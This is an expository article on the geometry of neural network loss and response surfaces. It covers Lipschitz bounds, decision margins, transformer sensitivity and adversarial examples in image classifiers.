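# The geometry of loss and response surfaces and the stability of deep network outputs

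## What are the loss surface and the response surface?

A deep neural network is a function, made of many simple layers, that takes an input x and weights w and gives an output f(x; w). The input is the data to process, such as an image or a text turned into numbers, and the weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The output might be one score for each class an image could belong to. The response surface is the output as a function of the input, with the weights held fixed. The loss surface, which much of the literature calls the loss landscape, is the network's error on a fixed set of data as a function of the weights.

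Both surfaces have far too many dimensions to draw. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the weights of a large language model are a point in a space of billions. Textbook pictures of hills and valleys, such as the one in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), show a two-dimensional slice through the loss surface.

Roughness can refer to the loss surface or the response surface, so using it to explain a model's behavior requires specifying which one. It might be offered as an explanation when a classifier changes its answer after a few pixels change, when a deployed model's outputs drift over months, or when a language model writes two different answers from almost the same start. Delattre (2025), in *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning*, treats sensitivity to the input and sensitivity to the weights as separate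 problems with separate remedies. A very small network shows why this separation is sensible.

Suppose the model f(x; w) = wx is trained on a single example (x, y) with the squared error (wx − y)². The response surface is a straight line in x with slope w, and the loss surface is a parabola in w with curvature 2x². If x = 100 and y = 1, the best weight is 0.01, so the response is almost flat while the loss has a curvature of 20,000. If x = 0.01 and y = 1, the best weight is 100, so the response is steep while the loss has a curvature of only 0.0002. This mismatch between the two surfaces may well be less extreme in real networks, but that has to be measured.

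### Slope, stretch and curvature

The gradient of a function with one output is the vector of its slopes along each input axis. For 3x₁ + 4x₂ the gradient is (3, 4), and its length, 5, is the slope in the steepest direction. A network with several outputs has one gradient per output, and stacking these as rows gives the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For example, the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁, ½x₂) has a Jacobian with 3 and ½ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it triples a change along the first axis and halves a change along the second. These stretch factors are the matrix's singular values. The largest, here 3, is the spectral norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector.

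The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For the loss w₁² + 100w₂², it has 2 and 200 on the diagonal, and moving w₂ away from the minimum raises the loss a hundred times as much as moving w₁ the same distance. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) takes the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, 200 in this example, as the worst-case curvature. Most papers use "sharpness" to mean this eigenvalue, though *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) notes that definitions differ. Some concern the response surface instead, such as the measure Poschl (2025) proposes in *The Curvature Rate λ*, which is built from derivatives with respect to the input.

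A derivative describes one point. The Lipschitz constant covers all of them: it is the smallest L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. The sine function has L = 1. The function x² has no global Lipschitz constant, since it steepens without end, but between −3 and 3 its local Lipschitz constant is 6. The connection to the Jacobian is direct. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) defines the local constant at a point as the norm of the Jacobian there, and obtains the global constant as the supremum of those norms over all points. Computing that supremum for a real network is hard, and bounds often have to stand in for it.

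A Lipschitz constant is also only an upper bound on how steep a function is. A function that is steep only in one small region, where no data fall, can have the same constant as a function that is steep everywhere.

### Four properties that "rough" runs together

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term" in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*. Roughness is no more precise, since the word refers to at least four different properties. These overlap, because a jump is steeper than any finite slope and bumps need a slope that keeps changing. But a surface can be steep without bending, or bumpy without being steep or having jumps. The table gives an example of each property on the interval from −½ to ½.

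| Property | Example | Largest slope | Curvature | Normalized total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep slope | 1000x | 1000 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast-changing slope | max(0, x) | 1 | all at x = 0 | 1 |
| Many small bumps | 0.001 sin(1000x) | 1 | up to 1000 | about 320 |
| Jump | 0 below x = 0, 1 above | no finite bound | 0 away from the jump | 1 |

The last column is based on total variation, which adds up every rise and fall along a line. Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, divide it by the length of the interval and by the function's range, so that a straight line scores 1 on a unit interval however steep it is. They were comparing two loss functions for training networks to solve the same equation. Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum were not enough for the comparison, because they describe a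 smooth bowl and the real surface had many small wells around its minima. So they measured the loss along random lines through the neighbourhood of each minimum and built a roughness index from how much the normalized total variation differed between lines. The loss function that was consistently rougher on this index also gave less accurate solutions.

The bumpy function in the table has a curvature of up to 1000, but its output never moves by more than 0.002, so high curvature alone is not evidence of unstable outputs. The opposite mistake, treating zero curvature as evidence of stable outputs, is possible with networks built from the ReLU, max(0, x), a standard nonlinear step between layers. As *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes, such a network is exactly linear inside each of many regions and bends only at their borders. Its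 second derivative with respect to the input is therefore almost surely zero at a randomly chosen point.

### Continuous scores and a choice that jumps

Linear maps, ReLUs and the other standard layers are continuous, so a network composed of them is continuous too. A small enough change in the input therefore changes the scores by as little as we like. But the input change may have to be extremely small, because continuity doesn't limit how fast the scores change with the input. The Lipschitz constant matters because it bounds that rate.

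The jump comes at the last step, when the system picks the option with the highest score. Suppose an image classifier gives the scores 5, 3 and 1. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next, here 2. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin falls to zero and the choice switches. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes this gap from the input margin, which is the shortest distance from an input to the boundary. Many authors call both "margin", which *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes as confusing.

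Together, the margin and the Lipschitz constant guarantee that a small enough input change cannot change the predicted class. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) explains this by treating the margin as wiggle room. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, an input change of length r moves the vector of scores by at most Lr and changes the gap between any two scores by at most √2·Lr. The class cannot change while √2·Lr is less than the margin. With a margin of 2 and L = 10, every input within about 0.14 of the original gets the same class. A change of class may therefore come from a steep surface, or from a gentle one where the input had little margin.

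Sparse mixture-of-experts models, a widely used design, are an exception to the rule that the network is continuous. A router scores many sub-networks ("experts") for each input and runs only the k with the highest scores. Where the k-th and the next expert tie, an arbitrarily small change in the input swaps one for the other and the output jumps, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds over a region containing the jump. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ties fill no volume and that most of the space near a tie lies near a tie between just two experts. It also proves that an input moving at random will almost surely reach a two-way tie eventually.

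### Where a perturbation enters, and in which direction

A perturbation is a small change to a network's input, hidden activations, weights or arithmetic. Changing a pixel or word perturbs the input. A researcher can add a vector to the hidden activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Further training or compression changes the weights. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits in their arithmetic, so the program that runs the network computes something slightly different from the function f.

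*Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) writes changes to the input, to all the weights or to one layer's weights as α + Δα, and applies the same measure to each. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) analyzes rounding, which is more complicated because each layer adds its own error and every later layer can amplify it. If three layers each stretch a change by a factor of at most 2, a change to the input grows by a factor of at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If an error of the same size enters at the input to each layer, the bound is 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 times that size.

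How much a network's output changes depends on the direction of the input change as well as the point where it starts. Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs and its Jacobian has one singular value of 100, with the rest zero. A unit change in the worst direction moves the output by 100. A unit change in a random direction has a root-mean-square effect of only 100/√10,000 = 1, because almost all of it lies along directions that don't affect the output. An attacker who can compute the worst direction can therefore change the output far more than random noise of the same size would, which is how adversarial examples work.

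That factor of a hundred depends on the perturbation spreading over all 10,000 dimensions. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that random changes to prompts substantially reduced language models' accuracy, even though the changes preserved the prompts' meaning. It attributes this to the relevant features spanning only four or five principal components. In four dimensions, one of them the sensitive one, the same calculation gives 100/√4 = 50. What counts as a typical perturbation therefore depends on the source of the perturbations and has to be checked for each source.

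### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026). The model then looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Text is discrete, but embeddings lie in a continuous space, and the network's formulas also apply at points between the embeddings of real tokens. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) studies the models as continuous functions on this basis.

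The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention moves information between tokens. For each position, it computes a relevance weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds in a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions. The feed-forward network works on each position alone. The two equations omit normalization, which rescales the vector before each of the two steps, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

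After the last layer the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting the user or operator chooses. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a less likely token can still come up (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Lowering T concentrates the probability on the top token, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes greedy decoding as the limit as T goes to zero.

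The steepness of this last step depends on T. At T = 1 the Lipschitz constant of softmax is ½; *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) notes that earlier papers had given it as 1. Dividing the logits by T changes the constant to 1/(2T), which grows without limit as T approaches 0. If two candidate tokens have logits 2.0 and 1.9 and a tiny perturbation swaps these values, the first token's probability falls from 52.5% to 47.5% at T = 1, and from 73% to 27% at T = 0.1. Under greedy decoding, the output switches from the first token to the second.

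The layers before it are continuous but hard to bound. Luo and colleagues report that standard attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region but no global one, because the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the text. Continuity can still limit how much the output changes. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a large class of decoder-only transformers, the change in next-token probabilities can be made arbitrarily small by changing a small enough fraction of the tokens and leaving the last one fixed. The fraction required does not depend on the length of the prompt. In the paper's test on a prompt of 190 zeros, changing one zero at random left the next token the same in all 100 trials for every model tested. Changes near the end of the prompt had the most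 effect.

### The claim in parts

The claim under test is that rough surfaces cause drift, sensitivity and unstable inference paths. An inference path is the sequence of tokens a model writes, with each token fed back as input for the next. Because of this feedback, whether inference paths are unstable is a different kind of question from whether the model is sensitive. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of deterministic chaos in models' internal states during step-by-step reasoning. But steepness at one step does not establish chaos. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studied a simplified loop that feeds back an average embedding instead of a chosen token, and found that the worst-case stretching per step could not distinguish chaotic runs from runs that settle into a repeating cycle.

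The claim therefore comes apart into statements that could be true or false independently:

- The response surface is steep enough, compared with the margins, for small input changes to flip outputs. This may hold in the worst direction and fail in typical ones.
- Rounding alone is enough to change a model's choice, even though the underlying function and its input are exactly the same.
- Once two runs differ slightly, the difference grows as the model feeds its own tokens back in, and does not die out.
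- Outputs drift because of roughness. Here one has to ask what is moving. If the weights are frozen the response surface stands still, and a gradual change in outputs needs another source, such as changing data or the text the model has already written.
- In trained networks, a sharp loss surface goes with a steep response surface. The one-weight example shows that mathematics does not force this.

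## How is a network's sensitivity measured, and how large is it?

Whether the response surface is steep enough to flip outputs depends on its Lipschitz constant. Nobody can compute this constant exactly for a network of practical size, so researchers calculate an upper bound from the weights alone and a lower bound by measuring the slope at many inputs. The two bounds can be within a factor of three of each other in a toy network but 40 orders of magnitude apart in a standard image classifier, so a claim that a network has a large Lipschitz constant means little unless it specifies which bound was computed.

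### An upper bound from the weights

Take a network with three weight matrices and a layer of ReLUs after each of the first two. A ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and 0 where it is negative. At a given input x, a layer of ReLUs therefore acts on small changes like a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros, which passes some neurons' changes on and blocks the rest. The chain rule then gives the Jacobian as a product of matrices, a form that Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use for any number of layers:

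J(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁

Only the D matrices depend on x. The most that successive matrices can do is multiply their stretch factors, so the spectral norm of a product never exceeds the product of the spectral norms. Each D has norm at most 1. Whatever the input, then,

L ≤ ‖W₃‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

Each factor in the product bound takes little computation to estimate. Luo and colleagues describe the usual method, power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, extended the bound to any function that a program can differentiate automatically.

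The product bound is easy to compute but can be very loose. Suppose a block applies W₁ = diag(10, 0.1), then a ReLU, then W₂ = diag(0.1, 10), where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. W₁ multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and W₂ reverses both scalings, so the block computes (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)), whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Both matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. Ten such blocks in a row, with ReLUs between them, raise the bound to 10²⁰, but the Lipschitz constant is still 1 because applying a ReLU repeatedly is the same as applying it once.

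A spectral norm measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector, but not in which direction. Here W₁ stretches along the first axis, and W₂ shrinks along that axis. Scaman and Virmaux point out that the product of the norms is exact only if every activation layer carries the most-stretched direction of one matrix onto the most-stretched direction of the next. They also worked out an idealized case, in which each matrix has one dominant singular value and the singular vectors of different layers are independent and random. Each activation layer then inflates the bound by a factor of about π, so the four activation layers between five linear layers inflate it by about π⁴, or nearly 100. Trained layers are not independent, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for real networks.

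One remedy is to consider adjacent matrices together. Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip bounds each pair of neighbours along with the ReLUs between them, which gives 10 for the ten blocks instead of 10²⁰. It requires a search over the on/off settings of a whole layer, and for wide layers Scaman and Virmaux use a heuristic search that can miss the maximum, so the result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Pintore and Després, who call the plain product the "worst bound", replace every matrix entry with its absolute value, multiply the matrices together, and take the norm of the result. This bound is valid when we measure a change by its largest coordinate or by the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, and it gives exactly 1 for the ten blocks. It is looser when positive and negative weights cancel, because it ignores the cancellation.

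### Why the exact constant is out of reach

The obvious way to find the exact constant is to try every on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Pintore and Després note that n neurons have 2ⁿ patterns, so 300 neurons already give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even this search can overestimate the constant in a deep network, because it includes many patterns that no input produces.

A very simple type of network shows that the difficulty is real and not just a matter of a clumsy method. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study networks with one hidden layer that add up their neurons with equal positive weights:

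f(x) = max(0, a₁·x) + max(0, a₂·x) + … + max(0, aₙ·x)

The gradient is the sum of the vectors aᵣ of the active neurons, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector one can make by adding up some of the aᵣ. With a₁ = (3, 0), a₂ = (0, 4) and a₃ = (−1, 0), the longest sum is a₁ + a₂, which has length 5. Adding a₃ would shorten it. The product bound here is about 6.9. Three vectors have only eight subsets to check, but hundreds have far too many, and choosing the best subset is an NP-complete problem. A fast method that always worked would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

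Scaman and Virmaux had already proved in 2018 that the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute for general two-layer ReLU networks. The newer result shows that it is hard to compute even when the network is convex in its input, although the minimum of such a network is easy to find. The problem is easier with few inputs, because with d inputs and n neurons it takes roughly nᵈ steps to list all the activation patterns that occur. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove, under standard assumptions, that no algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows with d.

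Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in general. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it well when changes are measured by their largest coordinate or by the sum of the coordinates' sizes. The hypothesis is that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) finds that approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) finds that approximating it to within about 5% is hard even for a deep ReLU network whose input is a single number.

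These theorems all concern the hardest networks of each kind, and their proofs build networks that encode puzzles. A particular trained network could be much easier. The theorems also do not rule out upper bounds that are always valid and often close.

### A tighter upper bound for small networks

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, developed the best known of these, LipSDP. It replaces each ReLU with an inequality that every ReLU satisfies. If a neuron's input moves by Δv, its output moves by some Δh in the same direction and no further. Hence Δh and Δv − Δh never have opposite signs, and

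Δh (Δv − Δh) ≥ 0

For a network with one hidden layer, multiply each neuron's inequality by a number λᵢ ≥ 0 of our choosing and add them up. Then look for the smallest ρ such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δh‖² ≥ 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δhᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ), where Δv = W₁Δx,

holds for every Δx and Δh. In the actual network the right-hand side is never negative, so the left-hand side isn't either. The output change W₂Δh is then at most √ρ times as long as the input change, which makes √ρ an upper bound on L. The search for ρ and the λᵢ is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices that standard software can solve to its global optimum.

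In the two-neuron example, choose λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 100 and ρ = 1. Moving everything to the left-hand side leaves

(Δx₁ − 0.1Δh₁)² + (Δx₂ − 10Δh₂)²

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore proves that L ≤ 1, the exact answer, where the product gave 100. The improvement comes from giving the two neurons very different multipliers. A cheaper version uses one multiplier for a whole layer, and in this example its best bound is about 50.

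Fazlyab and colleagues report bounds that almost equal the true constant for networks trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their most elaborate version should not be used as a guarantee, because it adds multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, and the inequality behind the coupling is false for ReLUs. Suppose one neuron's input rises from 1 to 2 and another's from −1 to 0. Both inputs rise by 1, so the coupled inequality would require both outputs to change by the same amount, but the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0. The version with one multiplier per neuron, which is the one Luo and colleagues present, does not have this problem. The computation it requires still grows quickly with the number of neurons, so LipSDP remains a tool for small networks.

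### A lower bound from the data

The lower bound on L is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over a sample of inputs, and computing it requires no theory of the weights. Each norm is the network's steepest slope at that input, so the largest cannot exceed L. It can be far below L, because a finite sample can miss a narrow steep region.

Measuring sensitivity from the Jacobian also takes a lot of computation. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimated that using all of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images would take almost as much computation as training the network once. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. For a language model working on a long text, the full Jacobian is too large to store, so *Chaos in reason* measures the stretching one component of a layer at a time. Multiplying those measurements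 together would bring back the looseness of the product bound.

Some methods estimate the true maximum by extrapolating from a sample. CLEVER, which Luo and colleagues review, samples gradients around an input, keeps the largest ones, and fits an extreme value distribution to them. The estimate could be too low, so a guarantee still requires an upper bound.

### How far apart the two bounds are

Khromov and Singh tracked both bounds through training in a range of ordinary networks. They also trained a toy network, small enough to check the bounds directly, to sort points in a 10-by-10 square into three classes. The lower bound, which is the largest slope at the training points, was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. The largest slope they measured at a million points spread over the square was 144.2, 6% above the lower bound. The slope was steepest at the decision boundaries, which had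 training points nearby because the classes overlapped.

For ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the gap was about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was around 10²⁷ even before training. Numbers like that require nothing strange in any single layer, as 50 factors of 3.5 already multiply to more than 10²⁷. (There was no upper bound to compute for their vision transformer, because attention has no global Lipschitz constant.)

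Khromov and Singh argued that the true Lipschitz constant is closer to the lower bound than to the upper one. In ResNet18, a smaller related network, they blended the thousand images with the largest Jacobian norms into a million new images and measured the norms again. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adversarially perturbed images raised the lower bound only slightly. This is good evidence about the region around the data, which they call the domain of the "effective" Lipschitz constant. It doesn't settle the global constant, since blends of photographs cover a tiny part of the space of all possible images. But the slope near real inputs usually matters most for a network's behaviour, and the product bound was useless as an estimate of that slope.

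They also varied the width of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. Both bounds rose with width until the network had just enough capacity to fit the training data, then fell. The test loss rose and fell in the same way, a pattern known as double descent. A network that can barely fit its data seems to have to bend sharply to do so, while a much wider one can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother fit. A theory known as the law of robustness makes a related connection between size and smoothness.

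When Khromov and Singh shuffled a growing share of CIFAR-10's labels, the lower bound first rose as the network fit the wrong labels, then fell once there were too many to memorize. The limiting case explains the fall. If labels of +1 and −1 are assigned at random with equal probability and the network cannot memorize them, its best prediction is 0 everywhere, a function with slope 0. Wider networks could memorize more wrong labels before the bound began to fall, and very wide ones fit random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

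### How training moves the constant

Training made the surface steeper in these experiments. In a fully connected network with hidden layers 256 neurons wide, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. In a network 65,536 neurons wide, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. The growth levelled off late in training.

*Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks* (Luo, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why the product bound grows. It models stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step, as a steady push plus random noise. The push raises a layer's spectral norm when it points along the direction that the layer already stretches most. The noise makes the norm fluctuate and also raises it on average. For example, if a layer has a single row of weights,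 (1, 0), its spectral norm is the length of that row. A sideways nudge of 0.1 in either direction increases the length from 1 to about 1.005, so nudges that cancel out on average still make the row longer.

In their experiments the push was typically ten times as strong as the noise, but the noise continued to have an effect after the network had nearly finished learning. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 344,370 steps, until it classified 99.996% of its training images correctly (and 68.5% of the test images), and the bound was still rising slowly at the end. Their theory predicts that it grows without limit. A finite run can't confirm that, and the levelling off that Khromov and Singh found suggests otherwise, though they trained different networks for different lengths of time.

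The two groups also got different results for wrong labels. Luo and colleagues found that the product bound fell steadily as they corrupted more of the labels in MNIST, with no initial rise. Random labels pull the weights in conflicting directions, which weakens the steady push on them. The two results may be compatible, since the data and networks were different and a product of norms need not change in step with the steepest slope at the data. Claims about how label noise affects "the Lipschitz constant" should therefore specify which bound was used.

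Recent work on language models has studied layer Jacobians because they also affect training. The backward pass multiplies by the same matrices to compute gradients. *MSign* (2026) relates a layer's Jacobian norm to the stable rank of its weights, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its stretching over different directions. If a matrix's squared singular values sum to 100, a stable rank of 100 gives a spectral norm of 1, while a stable rank of 4 gives a spectral norm of 5, although the overall size of the weights is the same. The paper reports that in training runs that become unstable, stable ranks collapse and the Jacobians of neighbouring layers line up. Together, these changes bring the true stretching closer to the product bound, and gradients can then grow exponentially with depth.

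Sensitivity does not always grow during training, however. *LBI* (2026) describes a variant of Mamba-3 that is divided into regions connected by narrow interfaces. Mamba-3 is a language-model design that carries a running state instead of using attention. The spectral norms of the Jacobians between regions, and of the products of these Jacobians across many regions, settled after a short initial phase and stayed bounded for the rest of training. The paper cautions that transformers may behave differently. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still list how the constant changes during training as an open problem.

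### Why the constant means little without the margin

A larger Lipschitz constant is not, on its own, evidence that a classifier's decisions are less stable. Multiplying all of the classifier's scores by ten makes every slope ten times as steep, so the constant is ten times as large. But the highest score is still the highest, so the classifier makes the same decision on every input.

Something like this rescaling happens in ordinary training. Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. If the right class scores 2 and the only other class scores 0, the loss is about 0.13. Multiplying both scores by ten reduces it to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Once a network classifies its training data correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its scores. This must explain some of the growth that researchers have measured, but probably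 not all of it. Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error, where the targets are fixed numbers and overshooting them increases the loss.

The constant also depends on the units of the input. If we record pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 and adjust the first layer to match, the constant becomes 255 times smaller, but the network's output for each image stays the same.

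Comparing the constant with the margin removes the problem with the scores. Recall that an input change of length r changes the gap between any two scores by at most √2·Lr. (The √2 comes from the extreme case, in which one score rises, the other falls by the same amount, and the rest stay still.) The class therefore cannot change as long as

r < margin / (√2·L)

With a margin of 6 and L = 20, this guaranteed radius is 6/28.3, or about 0.21. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the margin to 60 and L to 200, so the radius is still 0.21. Changing the pixel units changes the radius, but only because it changes what a distance of 1 means.

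In this formula, a looser bound gives a smaller radius. For an input with a margin of 2 in Khromov and Singh's toy network, the dense estimate of 144.2 gives a radius of 0.0098, while the product bound of 389.1 guarantees only 0.0036. The sampled lower bound would give 0.0104, but this radius is not guaranteed, because the lower bound is known to be too small. With a bound of 10²⁷, as for the untrained ResNet50, even a margin of 10 guarantees a radius of only 7 × 10⁻²⁷, whereas the smallest possible change to one pixel is about 0.004. This is why useful guarantees of this type generally come from networks trained under a Lipschitz limit. Another option is to use a local Lipschitz constant, which is often much smaller, but it has to hold over the whole ball around the input, and the guarantee cannot extend beyond that ball.

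A small guaranteed radius doesn't imply that a nearby input gets a different answer. Suppose a classifier has one input x and the two scores 1000x and 1000x + 1. Its Lipschitz constant is about 1,414 and its margin is 1, so the formula guarantees a radius of only 0.0005. But the second score is always higher by 1, so the predicted class never changes. Bounding the slope of the difference between the scores would have shown this, because that slope is zero.

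## Why can a tiny chosen change flip the output, and is that avoidable?

Ordinary image classifiers usually give a different answer to some input very close to the original, although a small guaranteed radius doesn't prove this. Szegedy and colleagues first observed it in 2013, according to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which gives the example of a panda picture. The network labels the picture correctly but gives a different label to a second picture that looks the same to a person. Researchers call the second picture an adversarial example. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one network worked on networks with other architectures and other training data. The cause was therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

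In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly in a high-dimensional space. This explanation applies even when the surface slopes gently.

### A gentle slope in 150,528 dimensions

Suppose a system computes the score s(x) = w·x for an ImageNet-size input of 150,528 values, where w is a vector of length 1. It picks one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. The score surface has no curvature, and its steepest slope is 1. A step of length e directly against w lowers the score by e, while a random step of the same length typically changes it by only e/√150,528, or about e/388. If an image has a score of 1, a chosen step slightly longer than 1 flips the class, while a random step would typically have to be nearly 400 long.

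A step of length 1 can also be too small to see. Suppose every entry of w is either 1/388 or −1/388. The best step then changes every brightness value by 1/388, or 0.0026, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. Each value contributes less than a hundred-thousandth to the change in the score, but all 150,528 contributions have the same sign and add up to 1. If the brightness changes had random signs instead, their contributions would nearly cancel.

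The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives an attacker this direction, at least locally, without a search. Computing it takes about as much work as one training step on one image. As in the example, Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss.

### Why large random noise misses the problem

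Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured the gap between chosen and random changes. They split three image datasets into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a convolutional network on each. Then they followed the gradient to find a small change that flipped each image. For every image they could flip, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball with a radius 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the chosen change, and checked whether any of the 2,000 flipped it too. They also ran the largest noise level on two ready-made ImageNet classifiers. These are the results for images outside the training data:

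| Images | Input dimensions | Flipped by a chosen change | Of those, flipped by noise up to 2× as long | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

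Random noise up to twice as long as a successful attack almost never flipped the output, even with 2,000 tries per image. On ImageNet, noise up to ten times as long rarely flipped it either. A developer who tested these classifiers with random noise would have concluded that they were stable.

Sutton and colleagues explain this with a flat decision boundary at distance ε from an image in n dimensions. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius δ, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

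½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, this limit is about one in ten million per draw. At that rate, 2,000 draws per image should flip at most one image in 5,000, but in the experiment they flipped 41% of the images. Either the real boundary bends towards the images or the attack missed a shorter route to it. If the true distance were half of what the attack found, the limit would rise to about 1% per draw, and 2,000 draws could easily be enough. The formula explains why noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples, but it doesn't predict how often noise will succeed.

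Whether random noise flips the output depends on the gap between the data and the boundary. In n dimensions, a random step of length δ moves an image only about δ/√n towards the boundary, so the noise covers less of a fixed gap as n grows. Sutton and colleagues also analyzed a model with no gap, in which the two classes fill two half-balls that meet at their flat faces. Most points in a high-dimensional half-ball lie very close to the flat face, so random noise flips a substantial share of them however large n is. A classifier can therefore pass a noise test because its data lie a modest distance from the boundary, even though that distance is far too small to stop an attacker.

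Adversarial examples can occur without a steep surface. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that large Jacobians, and hence large Lipschitz constants, might cause them. Steepness can do so, but Sutton and colleagues' models produce adversarial examples without it. In the linear example, they arise because a distance of 1 from the boundary is short compared with the changes that a person would notice.

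### Does high dimension make nearby errors inevitable?

A stronger geometric argument suggests that any classifier that makes mistakes must have adversarial examples. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. These errors are as far as possible from the other inputs when they form a single round cap. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, and a cap covering 1% of it begins only 2.33/√150,528, or about 0.006, above the equator. A typical input is therefore within about 0.006 of an error, while two typical inputs are about 1.4 apart.

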